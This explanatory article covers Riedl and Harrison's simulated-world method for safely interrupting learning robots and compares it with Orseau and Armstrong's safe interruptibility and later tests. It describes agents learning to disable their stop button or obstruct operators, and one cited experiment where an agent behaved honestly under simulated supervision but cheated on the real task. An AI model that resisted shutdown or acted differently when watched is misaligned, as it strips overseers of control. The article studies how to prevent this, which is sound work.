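# Riedl's virtualization approach to the big red button problem

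## Why might a learning robot disable its own stop button?

The virtualization approach is a proposed way to stop a learning robot without teaching it to resist being stopped. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced it in 2016 and developed it with Brent Harrison in a March 2017 paper. Pressing the stop button gives a human control of the robot's body and, at the same time, connects the learning program to a simulated world. The program continues its task there and keeps collecting reward, so it never records a loss from the interruption.

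The design addresses what Riedl calls the big red button problem. If interruption reduces its reward, a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to disable the button or keep people away from it. It can learn this from reward alone, without understanding what the button is for.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state, described by details such as where the robot stands and what its sensors report. It picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Designers choose the rewards so that doing the task well brings a high total. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy, and it learns by changing this policy to increase its long-run total reward.

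Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. An agent that earns 10 at every step forever therefore has a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

A new agent doesn't know which actions are good, so it has to explore. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with some small probability ε it takes a random one.

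Q-learning, the method at the centre of this subject, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. The entry is the Q-value, the agent's current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it got and s′ the state it landed in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for any action a′ available in the new state. The second bracket is therefore a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing as well as the agent knows how. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. Q-learning uses no world model, so the agent has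 only the table, with no separate account of which states follow from which actions.

Suppose a robot is on a high-reward cell, where the entry for "stay" is 100. An operator presses the button and drags the robot one cell away. The robot gets −1 for that step, and the best entry in its new state is also 100, because it can walk straight back. The new estimate for "stay" is −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. With α at 0.1, the entry drops from 100 to 98.9, and further presses lower it more.

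### An accident that pays

In the example on the project page where Riedl first set out the idea, a robot blocks its stop button by chance and then learns to keep doing it. The robot trains over many trials, and in some of them the operator presses the button and cuts the work short. In one trial the robot, moving at random, happens to block the button, so the trial runs longer than usual and the robot earns more reward. The update rule treats this like any other success. It raises the entries for the actions that led to the blocked button, so the robot repeats them more often, and the "max" term passes the gain back to earlier states over repeated visits.

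Riedl briefly gave the same explanation to the interviewer Conn in *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system gets small amounts of reward for what it does, and a robot loses that reward when somebody turns it off. Riedl said the danger lies in the future, when robots are sophisticated enough to learn that they have an off switch. A robot that can't sense its button, reach it, or get in the operator's way has little opportunity to learn how to avoid being stopped.

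When the agent can reach the button, though, its exploration works against the designers. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, lists conditions under which Q-learning's estimates are mathematically guaranteed to settle on the correct values. One is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. If one of those actions disables the button, an agent that meets this condition will eventually take it. The paper also cites a program, described by Murphy in 2013, that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, even though nobody had rewarded pausing.

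This worry is more modest than the usual one about off switches. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whom Orseau and Armstrong cite, were concerned with very capable systems that would resist shutdown because they could foresee its effect on their goals. A Q-learner can't foresee that effect, so it would first have to discover by chance that disabling the button helps it.

### When does disabling pay?

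A simple example, with invented numbers rather than results from a published experiment, shows the trade-off the robot faces. The robot earns 10 for each step it ends on its task cell and −1 for each step it ends anywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The button is in the next cell and is pressed only while the robot is on the task cell. Each press drags the robot one cell away from the button for one step, and then the robot walks back.

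If nobody ever presses the button, staying put is worth 100. Disabling the button takes three steps. The robot walks over (−1), disables it (−1, discounted to −0.9) and returns, and from the return step on it earns 10 a step undisturbed (100, discounted twice to 81). The detour is worth 79.1 in total, so a robot that is never interrupted has no reason to make it.

Now let a press come with probability p at each step on the task cell, and call the value of staying V. With probability 1 − p the robot gets 10 and remains where it was. With probability p it gets −1, and then 10 on the following step for coming back:

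V = (1 − p) × (10 + 0.9V) + p × (−1 + 0.9 × (10 + 0.9V))

Solving for V gives (10 − 2p) / (0.1 + 0.09p). Staying is worth about 89.9 at p = 0.1, which is better than the detour, and 74.0 at p = 0.3, which is worse. The two options are equal when p is about 0.23, so the robot does better by disabling the button if the operator presses it more often than roughly once in four steps.

That threshold varies a good deal with the set-up. If the button is two cells away instead of one, disabling it is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.5, and at four cells it is never worthwhile, however often the operator presses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives more weight to the distant future, and disabling the adjacent button becomes worthwhile once p passes about 0.02, or one press in fifty steps. For the button four cells away, the threshold is about 0.08. Designers generally want a robot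 with long tasks to give weight to the distant future, but this also makes the loss from a one-off detour small compared with a lifetime of small losses from interruptions.

The calculation assumes that when the agent chose "stay" and an operator moved it, the agent attributed the result to "stay", as if its own choice had caused the move. Orseau and Armstrong's method changes that attribution, while Riedl's changes what the agent experiences.

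### The simple remedies

One of several easier fixes is to train the robot fully, stop its learning, and only then put it to work with a button. Orseau and Armstrong accept that this is safe, since a fixed policy cannot pick up new habits. They think the real problem is with agents that must keep learning because their surroundings change, and a robot that works among people is probably one of them.

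On his project page, Riedl considers other solutions and finds them insufficient. The first is to hide the button from the agent's sensors. In his demonstration, such an agent earned about 7,327 points. An agent that nobody interrupted earned 9,967 in the grid world of his first published tests, though the demonstration may not match that set-up in every detail. The lost points give the agent an incentive to avoid interruptions, because any behaviour that makes presses rarer will win some of them back. The agent can learn such behaviour without seeing the button. It might learn to stand in a certain doorway, for example, if interruptions are rare there.

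An example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how reward lost to interruptions can change a robot's behaviour even with no stop button in view. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot earns nothing for the trip. This lowers the expected reward of an outdoor trip from 1 to 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. It hasn't disabled anything, but it has learned to avoid interruption by neglecting the job its owners cared about most.

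Another option is to let the agent see the button but prevent it from disabling it, say by putting the switch in a locked case. In Riedl's demonstration of this, the agent earned about 5,743 points, so on the same rough scale it has even more to gain from avoiding presses. The case protects the button but not the operator. In the interview with Conn, Riedl said he fears that robots will learn they can stop humans from stopping them, which would put people in harm's way. A robot that cannot break the switch can perhaps still block the corridor, and designers would have to anticipate every such route.

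Switching off learning while the button is down looks more promising, since the agent then records nothing about the interruption itself. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted stretches from the agent's history is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if a robot sometimes slips on an icy ramp and its operator presses the button at every slip, deleting those moments leaves a record of only safe crossings, from which the robot will learn that the ramp is safe. Another problem arises when the button is released. Learning resumes while the robot is away from its task, and the robot loses reward until it gets back. A learning method that credits whole stretches of behaviour with their total reward would include that loss. Riedl and Harrison address this with phased restoration, a two-step return that gets the robot back to its work before the agent leaves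 the simulated world.

The last candidate is to give the agent a bonus reward for each interruption, but the bonus has to be exactly the right size. In the example above, an undisturbed step is worth 100 to an agent that expects no further losses and a step with a press is worth 89, so a bonus of 11 leaves the agent indifferent at any value of p. With a bonus of 12, the agent gains from every press and does best by provoking the operator, for instance by starting to do something dangerous. A bonus of 11 is also correct only for a drag of one cell. A longer drag loses the agent more reward, so the designers would need a new figure for each press. Armstrong proposed "compensatory rewards" in 2015 to cancel the bias from a single interruption, an idea that Orseau and Armstrong describe as a first stab at the problem. They want an agent to learn neither to prevent interruption nor to seek it.

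### From headline to paper

Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, released their work at the start of June 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley announced it on 1 June as a new angle on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that helps its operators correct or replace it and does not resist them. MIRI described interruptibility as formalizing one part of corrigibility, the requirement that an agent act as though it will not be interrupted again, no matter how many times it has been interrupted before.

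On 3 June, Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) credited the company with a device for interrupting artificial intelligence. Myers (2016), writing for the World Economic Forum, noted that people were also calling it a "kill switch". Orseau and Armstrong had defined what it means for interruptions to leave learning undistorted, and proved that some learning algorithms meet the definition or can do so after a small change, but they had not built a switch. On 8 June, a statement from Armstrong's institution, the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), more accurately described a method for interrupting learning agents safely and repeatedly. The two researchers were due to present the work later that month at a conference in New York on uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

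Riedl responded with a project page in 2016. He later told Conn that Google and its partners had changed the basic algorithms inside learning robots to make them less able to learn about the button, and that the Georgia Tech team wanted a different approach. The team took its idea from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world, and reversed the roles. Riedl and Harrison released their paper in March 2017 and revised it in November 2018, with new results and a new title, *Enter the Matrix: Safely Interruptible Autonomous Systems via Virtualization*.

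## How does the simulated world work, and what did the tests show?

Riedl's button acts on the connection between the learning program, called the agent, and the robot's body. The agent receives sensor readings and rewards through this connection and uses it to send commands to the motors. A switch there can connect the agent to a different world without altering the agent.

### One press, step by step

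Suppose somebody presses the button while the robot is on its task cell, earning 10 a step. The system replaces the agent's real sensor data with data from a simulator. The simulation must start from the robot's current situation so that the first simulated readings follow from the last real ones. The agent's commands now move a simulated body, and its reward comes from a simulated copy of the task. The real robot receives no commands from the agent, so it stands still unless the operator steers it by remote control. Riedl described this to Conn as a robot that keeps doing what it wants while its real body has stopped moving.

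From this point, the robot's real position can differ from the position the agent receives. The operator may drive the real robot several cells away while the agent's data still show it on the task cell.

The agent may be able to detect the press, and in Riedl and Harrison's tests its state includes whether the button is down. Their method depends on the press not affecting the agent's reward. In the earlier example, an ordinary press cut the new estimate for "stay" from 100 to 89. In the simulated world, the same step gives a reward of 10 and leaves the agent on its cell, so the new estimate is still 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. With practice, the agent learns that being on the cell is worth as much with the button down as with it up. Leaving to disable the button would then only lose it reward.

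Arnold and Scheutz describe the result as closer to exile than to shutdown in *The “big red button” is too late*. They also point out that the scheme leaves little room for error, because even a slight effect on future reward might make the system more likely to resist the diversion. The size of effect needed depends on the discount factor and on how far away the button is, as in the earlier example.

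### The way back

When the button is released, the real robot may be some distance from its task. Riedl's first version, on the 2016 project page, reconnected the agent to its body immediately. Suppose the operator has left the robot three cells away. The agent earns a reward of 10 on its last simulated step, and its next reading shows it three cells from where it was. That position has a value of 79.1, since the robot must take two steps at −1 before it lands on the cell again. The new estimate for "stay" is 10 + 0.9 × 79.1, or about 81 instead of 100, so the simulation has only postponed the loss until the release.

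Riedl and Harrison's remedy is phased restoration. When the operator releases the button, the system copies the agent and gives the copy control of the real robot. The copy chooses actions using the Q-values the agent had at that moment and never updates them. The original agent stays in the simulated world, where it keeps working, collecting reward and learning. The copy moves the robot back towards its task without learning from any reward lost on the way.

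The second phase begins when the real robot receives the highest reward the agent has observed so far. The system then deletes the copy and connects the original agent to the real sensors and motors. The original's Q-values, including any changes it made during the simulation, replace the frozen ones and control the robot from then on.

Waiting for the highest reward is meant to prevent a visible drop in reward at the switch. In the simulation, a well-trained agent will usually be collecting the best reward it knows. If the real robot is collecting the same reward at the switch, the agent's reward stays at 10 per step. Only one cell in the grid world gives a positive reward, so the real and simulated positions also match, and the agent's data contain no sign that the robot ever left.

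Arnold and Scheutz propose a system that regularly tests a robot's ethical behaviour. It uses copying the other way round, leaving the original in the real world and putting the copy in the simulation, partly because anything an agent learned in a simulated test would otherwise have to be undone. Riedl and Harrison keep what the agent learns in simulation, so a mistake in the simulator can affect the Q-values that later control the robot.

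### Where the handover rule can fail

Riedl and Harrison tested their rule in a world with a single source of positive reward. Some hypothetical examples suggest how it would behave in other worlds.

Suppose a faulty sensor once records a reward of 15 for a step that normally earns 10, making 15 the highest observed reward. After the next button press, the frozen copy brings the robot back to its cell and receives 10 a step, but the reward never reaches 15 again, so the handover never happens. The robot does its job, but a program that can't learn controls it, and the original agent learns only about the simulation.

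A large one-off reward causes a different failure. A robot might earn 10 a step for sorting and a single bonus of 50 for taking the day's parcel to a depot five cells away. If the press comes after the delivery, the frozen copy has to run the robot until the next day's parcel. The handover then happens at the depot, although the agent's last simulated reading showed it at the sorting cell. Ignoring later bonuses, standing at the depot is worth about 62, because the robot has to walk back. The agent's new estimate for its last simulated action is 10 + 0.9 × 62, or about 66, a bigger drop than in the immediate-return example.

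The rule causes trouble here because it uses only one step's reward, not the rewards that follow. A rule that compared Q-values would not take effect until the robot was back at the sorting cell. It would also be less affected by the lucky 15, since a Q-value averages over many visits, but it would still depend on the agent having learned accurate values.

Neither rule checks whether the danger has passed. If a child sits down beside the workbench, the operator can press the button and drive the robot away. But the frozen copy has the same policy that took the robot to the bench, where the reward is highest, so on release it heads straight back. Arnold and Scheutz raise this worry when they ask what would prevent a system from repeatedly returning to the point where somebody interrupted it. The operator can always press again, and the original agent, still in the simulation, will record no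 loss, but the presses will never teach it to keep away from the child.

Some newer methods for supervised robots consider safety when deciding whether to return control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other embodied systems, describes ThriftyDAgger, which returns control to the robot when its proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the estimated risk of failing the task has fallen below a threshold. Rules of this kind can also fail to return control. In the lid-opening tests of *AutoIntervene* (2026), the older method LazyDAgger left the human operator in control because the robot's proposals still differed widely from the operator's actions during recovery. The system being tested added a check on the risk of the robot's next action, which prevented it from returning control too early.

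Other researchers deliberately let the robot learn from being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) treat an emergency stop as evidence that the robot's behaviour was unacceptable. They score each stop as −1 and train the robot to avoid stops. Riedl's simulated world keeps this evidence from the agent, which can be a drawback, as the example of the child at the workbench shows.

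Their results also illustrate why Riedl would want to withhold it. In one test, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground, so it never landed. Pronovost and colleagues got it to land by also penalizing departures from the policy it had before the stops. Their work suggests that a robot can learn from interruptions without abandoning its task, but stops still reduce its reward, and they did not study robots that could disable the stop.

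An override can also disrupt a robot's memory, a problem Riedl and Harrison's tests could not reveal because a Q-learner acts only on its current state. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of past observations. They compared pairs of flights with the same starting conditions, one with a temporary override and one without. When a human operator did the overriding, the standard policy failed with the override but succeeded without it in about 65% of all pairs. This figure is rough because it comes from one operator and forty flights for each design. The memory itself caused part of the damage, since collisions rose when the researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one. Wiping the memory when the policy regained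 control made the results worse because it also erased useful information.

Those drones observed the real world throughout the override, but an agent returning from Riedl's simulation would remember events that never happened, and only the frozen copy would remember what did. The designers would have to choose whether the robot keeps the original's memory, which is partly false, or the copy's, which records the interruption that the procedure is meant to hide. Conrad and colleagues reduced that 65% to between 21% and 25% by telling the policy when somebody else's action had replaced its own, which is close to the opposite of Riedl's approach.

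### Five cases in a grid world

Riedl and Harrison tested their method in a small grid world with tabular Q-learning. The agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps. It earned 10 points for each step on a blue cell and −1 for each step anywhere else, so a step off the task earned 11 points less than a step on it. A simulated human could go to the button and press it, and the agent could walk to the button and disable it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments published later the same year, includes a similar one in which the agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables its off-switch.

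The scores are the rewards the agent recorded in a trial. Dividing the missing points by 11 gives the number of steps it recorded off the task.

| Set-up | Score | Recorded steps off the task | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presses | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Presses only after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Ordinary button during training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
| Simulated world, phased restoration | 9,967 | 3 | No |
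| Simulated world, immediate return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

If nobody presses the button, the agent takes three steps to reach the blue cell and then stays there. This gives the theoretical maximum reward, and disabling the button would only lower the agent's reward.

The second agent had never encountered a pressed button in training, so its Q-values for states with the button down were all still zero. It therefore moved at random during each of the 50 presses and found its way back after each release. It scored the lowest of the five, but it left the button alone because it had finished training before the presses began.

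The third agent shows the big red button problem. Trained with an ordinary button, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the blue cell. The detour took two extra steps off the task and reduced its score by 22 points, but it prevented every later interruption.

The fourth score matches the first, so by the agent's own record, the presses lost it no points. But the real robot spent 263 steps either under remote control away from the blue cell or walking back to it. At 11 points a step, that comes to 2,893 points, roughly the amount that came from the simulation. The robot's real work was worth only about 7,100. The third robot did more useful work than the fourth because nobody could stop it any longer. A high score therefore shows that the agent has no reason to resist, but it is a poor measure of how much work the robot did.

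Immediate return lowered the recorded score by 209 points, or 19 steps. This agent didn't disable the button in 10,000 trials either, but the scores suggest that it had a reason to, since the agent that disabled an ordinary button earned 9,945 points, 187 more than this one. Riedl and Harrison took the gap as a sign that such an agent could eventually learn to disable the button.

### The 2018 failure

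The revised paper of November 2018 describes a test with the button moved and the −1 penalty for steps off the task removed. The agent now disabled the button every time with immediate return, but still left it alone with phased restoration.

The button's new position probably matters more than the missing penalty. In trials of fixed length, using rewards of 10 and 0 instead of 10 and −1 shifts and rescales all the rewards together, so the behaviour with the highest total reward stays the same. The missing penalty can still affect what an agent tries early in training, when its Q-values are all zero. Moving the button changes the length of the detour, which in the earlier example determined whether the button was worth disabling.

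This result counts against Riedl's first design more than the 209 lost points did. Moving the agent into a simulated world did not protect the button when the agent returned to a robot that was away from its task. The result also shows that good behavior in one layout establishes little, since the immediate-return agent had behaved well through 10,000 trials in the first layout.

### What the authors leave unproved

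Riedl and Harrison say they have no formal proof that a Q-learning agent can't learn to disable the button under their method. As a check, they report that the agent in their experiments could not earn more reward than it already did. The check is strong for this grid because 9,967 is the maximum reward, and any detour to the button must lower the agent's total. In most real tasks nobody knows the maximum, so designers couldn't repeat the comparison.

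They also acknowledge that the task was very simple, with one source of positive reward that the robot could easily get back to. A grid world is also easy to simulate exactly, unlike most places where robots work.

Their last condition is that, when someone presses the button, the agent's policy must already be good enough to guide the robot back to the highest reward it has observed. They presume that interruptions will be rare enough for the agent to explore and learn a good deal, without risk to people, before anyone needs the button. That may hold for a robot that trains in an empty laboratory, but one that learns among people is likely to need stopping most often at the start, when its policy is poorest. A frozen copy that doesn't know the way back can't learn it, and the original agent has to stay in the simulation for as long as the copy wanders.

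## How does it differ from Orseau and Armstrong's method?

Riedl's button changes what the agent observes but leaves it free to choose its own actions. In Orseau and Armstrong's method, the agent keeps receiving real sensor readings and rewards, but another policy chooses the robot's actions during an interruption. The agent's record then looks as though the agent itself had decided to behave differently for a while. This method needs no simulator, and the agent's data always match the robot's real position.

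### A button that sometimes fails

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption with three components. The initiation function, I, gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should begin in the current situation. For a simple stop button, I is 1 while the button is down and 0 otherwise, but it could also respond to a detector that recognises a cliff edge. The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away. Finally, θ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. If π is the agent's own policy, the robot takes action a with probability

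θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

The designers build θ into the agent. It sets how often a button press works, not how often people press the button. If θ is 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of keeping control at each step while the button is down, so an operator who holds it down for ten steps has only about a 35% chance of controlling all ten.

The stop button has to be unreliable at first so that the agent can explore. Suppose an operator presses the button whenever the robot reaches the top of a staircase, and the interruption policy always backs it away. If every press worked, the agent would never try anything else there, and its Q-values for the other actions would never improve. θ, the probability that a press works, therefore has to start below 1 and rise towards it slowly.

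The probability θ that a press takes effect must rise toward 1 slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often. An ε-greedy agent with m actions tries any given action at random with probability at least ε/m. If the operator presses constantly, the action goes ahead only when the press fails, so this minimum falls to ε(1 − θ)/m. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The minimum is then cc′/(mn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is guaranteed to try the action infinitely often. If θ rose faster, as 1 − c′/n, the terms would shrink like 1/n^1.5 and their sum would be finite, so the agent could stop trying the action for good.

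With c′ = 1, a press works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% on the ten-thousandth. With c′ = 0.01, it works 99% of the time from the first visit, but under constant pressing the agent tries the blocked actions one-hundredth as often. The other schedule depends on the total number of steps, t, and sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, θ takes about 10^43 steps to reach 0.99.

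### What they proved

Roughly, a policy is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't stop it from becoming optimal for the uninterrupted task. The formal definition requires that, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the following true with probability 1:

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here h_t is the interrupted agent's history up to time t. V^π is the discounted reward it can expect from then on if it follows its own policy and nobody interrupts it again, and V* is the same for the best possible policy. A weaker version requires only that the gap between the two, averaged over time, shrink to zero. An agent that meets the definition eventually acts as if no further interruption will come, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke one. The definition sets no limit on how long this takes.

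Q-learning is safely interruptible without any change to its update rule, because the rule's "max" term values the next state by the best action available there, whatever the robot does next. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration.

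Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy. It replaces the "max" term with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. In the task-cell example, where "stay" is worth 100 and "move" is worth 89, suppose the agent stays, earns 10, and is then overridden and made to move. Q-learning's new estimate for the original "stay" is 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, while Sarsa's is 10 + 0.9 × 89 = 90.1. With Sarsa, the interruption therefore lowers the value the agent learns for being on the cell.

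Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions can permanently distort what Sarsa learns. In their example, the agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to another where the reward is 1 per step, but where interruptions force an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5 and θ at 0.5 or more, moving is worth at most 1.75 and staying is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, although moving would be worth 2 without interruptions. Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change. It updates its estimate using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the robot has carried out a different one.

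Orseau and Armstrong's last result is about an idealized agent that no real computer could run. It goes through a fixed list of possible worlds, plans perfectly for the first one that fits its observations, and sometimes explores at random. With slightly more frequent exploration and θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), this agent meets the weaker version of the definition in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They offer it as a theoretical counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist shutdown. The result doesn't explain how to build such an agent.

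### Why the same algorithm disabled Riedl's button

The agent in *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) also used Q-learning, and it learned to disable an ordinary button. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the interruption is attributed to different actions in the two set-ups.

In the grid world, the remote control is part of the environment. When the operator drags the robot one cell away, Q-learning assigns the new estimate of 89 to "stay", the action the agent chose. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the override replaces the action itself, so Q-learning assigns the 89 to "move". That is the correct value of moving off the cell, whether the agent or the operator decides to do it. In Riedl's simulated world, Q-learning again updates the estimate for "stay", but the agent receives a reward of 10 and remains on its cell.

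| Set-up | Action charged | New estimate | Value of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | Stay | 89 | Falls |
| Orseau and Armstrong's override | Move | 89 | Remains 100 |
| Riedl's simulated world | Stay | 100 | Remains 100 |

The override also avoids a problem with the robot's return to its task. If the operator leaves the robot three cells from its task, the agent loses reward on the way back, but those steps update only the entries for the cells it crosses. Positions away from the task are worth less, so the agent learns nothing false and doesn't need phased restoration.

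This works only if the agent could have taken the interrupting actions itself. When an operator steers the robot through its own motors, the software can record each command. If two people lift the robot onto a trolley, the agent's table probably has no matching action, and attributing the move to whatever action the agent had chosen would bring back the original problem.

Riedl and Harrison misdescribe Orseau and Armstrong's method on two points. They place the new parameter, evidently θ, in the Q-learning equation, but it belongs to the interruption scheme. They also write that designers must find its schedule by experiment, but Orseau and Armstrong give explicit schedules and prove that they work. The complaint about experiment still has some practical basis, because the proof leaves c and c′ open and somebody would have to tune them for a real robot. Riedl's remark to Conn about changes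 to the robots' basic algorithms applies to Sarsa but not to Q-learning.

### The link to compensatory rewards

Armstrong had earlier tried to solve the problem by changing what an agent values. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turns against humanity. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong's remedy is to adjust its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. For outcomes in which the explosives go off, the adjusted utility is

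u − (expected utility if they go off) + (expected utility if they don't)

On average, the AI then values both possibilities equally and gains nothing by interfering. The designers can make this change without understanding the rest of the utility function.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extends the idea to an agent whose goals its designers want to change. The agent receives compensation equal to what it expected under the old goal minus what it expects under the new one. Armstrong rejects the alternative of making an AI believe that nobody will ever press its button, because the belief is hard to define and giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have dangerous, unpredictable effects. Riedl's method is open to a similar objection because it relies on false observations, although in a Q-learner these can distort only a table of values.

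Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, connect these compensations to the interruption scheme. For Sarsa, the correction to the updated Q-value is

α × γ × [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

where a is the action the agent's own policy would have taken next and a′ is the one the override imposed. In the task-cell example, with α at 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × (100 − 89) = 0.99, exactly enough to cancel the effect of the forced move. For Q-learning the correction is zero. Safe Sarsa thus amounts to Sarsa with the right compensation, which the agent calculates from its own table. This avoids the difficulty with hand-set bonuses.

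None of these methods gives an agent a reason to look after its button. Armstrong points out that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs the materials. Similarly, a robot under either Riedl's method or the override might cut the button's cable if the cable lay across its shortest route to work.

### Costs and reach

Orseau and Armstrong's method has a proof and needs no simulated world, but the proof covers particular algorithms and describes only their long-run behavior. Riedl's method has been demonstrated in a grid world and depends on a faithful simulator. It should in principle work with any learning algorithm, because an agent that receives the same rewards whether or not the button is pressed gains nothing by preventing a press.

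Riedl's button also has an advantage early in training. It can stop the real robot on every press because the agent can keep exploring in the simulated world, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's override has to fail some of the time, even at the top of the staircase. However, Riedl's agent would learn about falling downstairs only from simulated falls, so if the simulator made them harmless, the agent would wrongly learn that falling is safe.

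Both approaches keep the agent from learning why people interrupt it. If the warehouse robot records each rainy-day shutdown as its own action, Q-learning keeps valuing the outdoor trip at 1, and the robot keeps going out in the rain, as its owners want. But not learning the reason is a drawback in the earlier example of the child at the workbench. Orseau and Armstrong also note that an agent should prepare for some interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning, and that this may need a completely different solution.

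The guarantee for a single agent can fail when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too close. So Bob's car learns to follow closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely. A safely interruptible algorithm in each car doesn't prevent this, because Adam's interruptions are part of the environment Bob's car learns from.

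For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signalling each interruption and removing the affected experiences from the training data. Deleting data can introduce bias, but they prove that in their setting the remaining data have the same transition probabilities as uninterrupted data. Moving Adam's agent into a simulated world wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because Bob's car would still be behind a real car that brakes.

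### Tests of overridden agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* included an early test with neural networks, the off-switch environment. The agent had to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held it until the end of the episode. It then lost 1 point a step and missed the 50 points for reaching its goal. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to take a detour to disable the switch. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, left the switch alone, but only after the researchers made a small change to its code so that it learned from the action the agent carried out. If the interruption replaced "left" with "up", for example, Rainbow learned from "up". The result fits the explanation of Riedl and Harrison's test and suggests that the override can work beyond the small tables that the proof covers.

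Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to almost any kind of override, including ones that depend on the agent's whole policy. They proved that Q-learning still ignores such overrides if it explores enough. They also showed that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether the agent will resist. Their "virtual" Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and also ignores overrides.

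When Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. The results reversed in a second test, where drinking whisky earned a small reward but made the agent's later actions mostly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself. The other two avoided it. Langlois and Everitt note that designers could get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action to record. Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the record contained the intended action, but it leaves the off switch alone only if the record contains the action carried out.

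Another of their tests shows why a developer might prefer an agent that ignores overrides. The agent could do a real task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and, if it cheated there, aborted the real task with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning cheated in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat on the real task. The evolution strategy earned more reward, but Q-learning's failure made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

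*Discovering Agents* (2022), which models the same kind of override with causal diagrams, notes that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores how people may change its decisions. Q-learning's safety therefore depends on its update rule not accounting for these changes, and other training methods may account for them.

This matters for current language models because developers who train them with reinforcement learning usually use policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely when high reward follows. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradient, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A2C, which disabled its switch, is a policy-gradient method.

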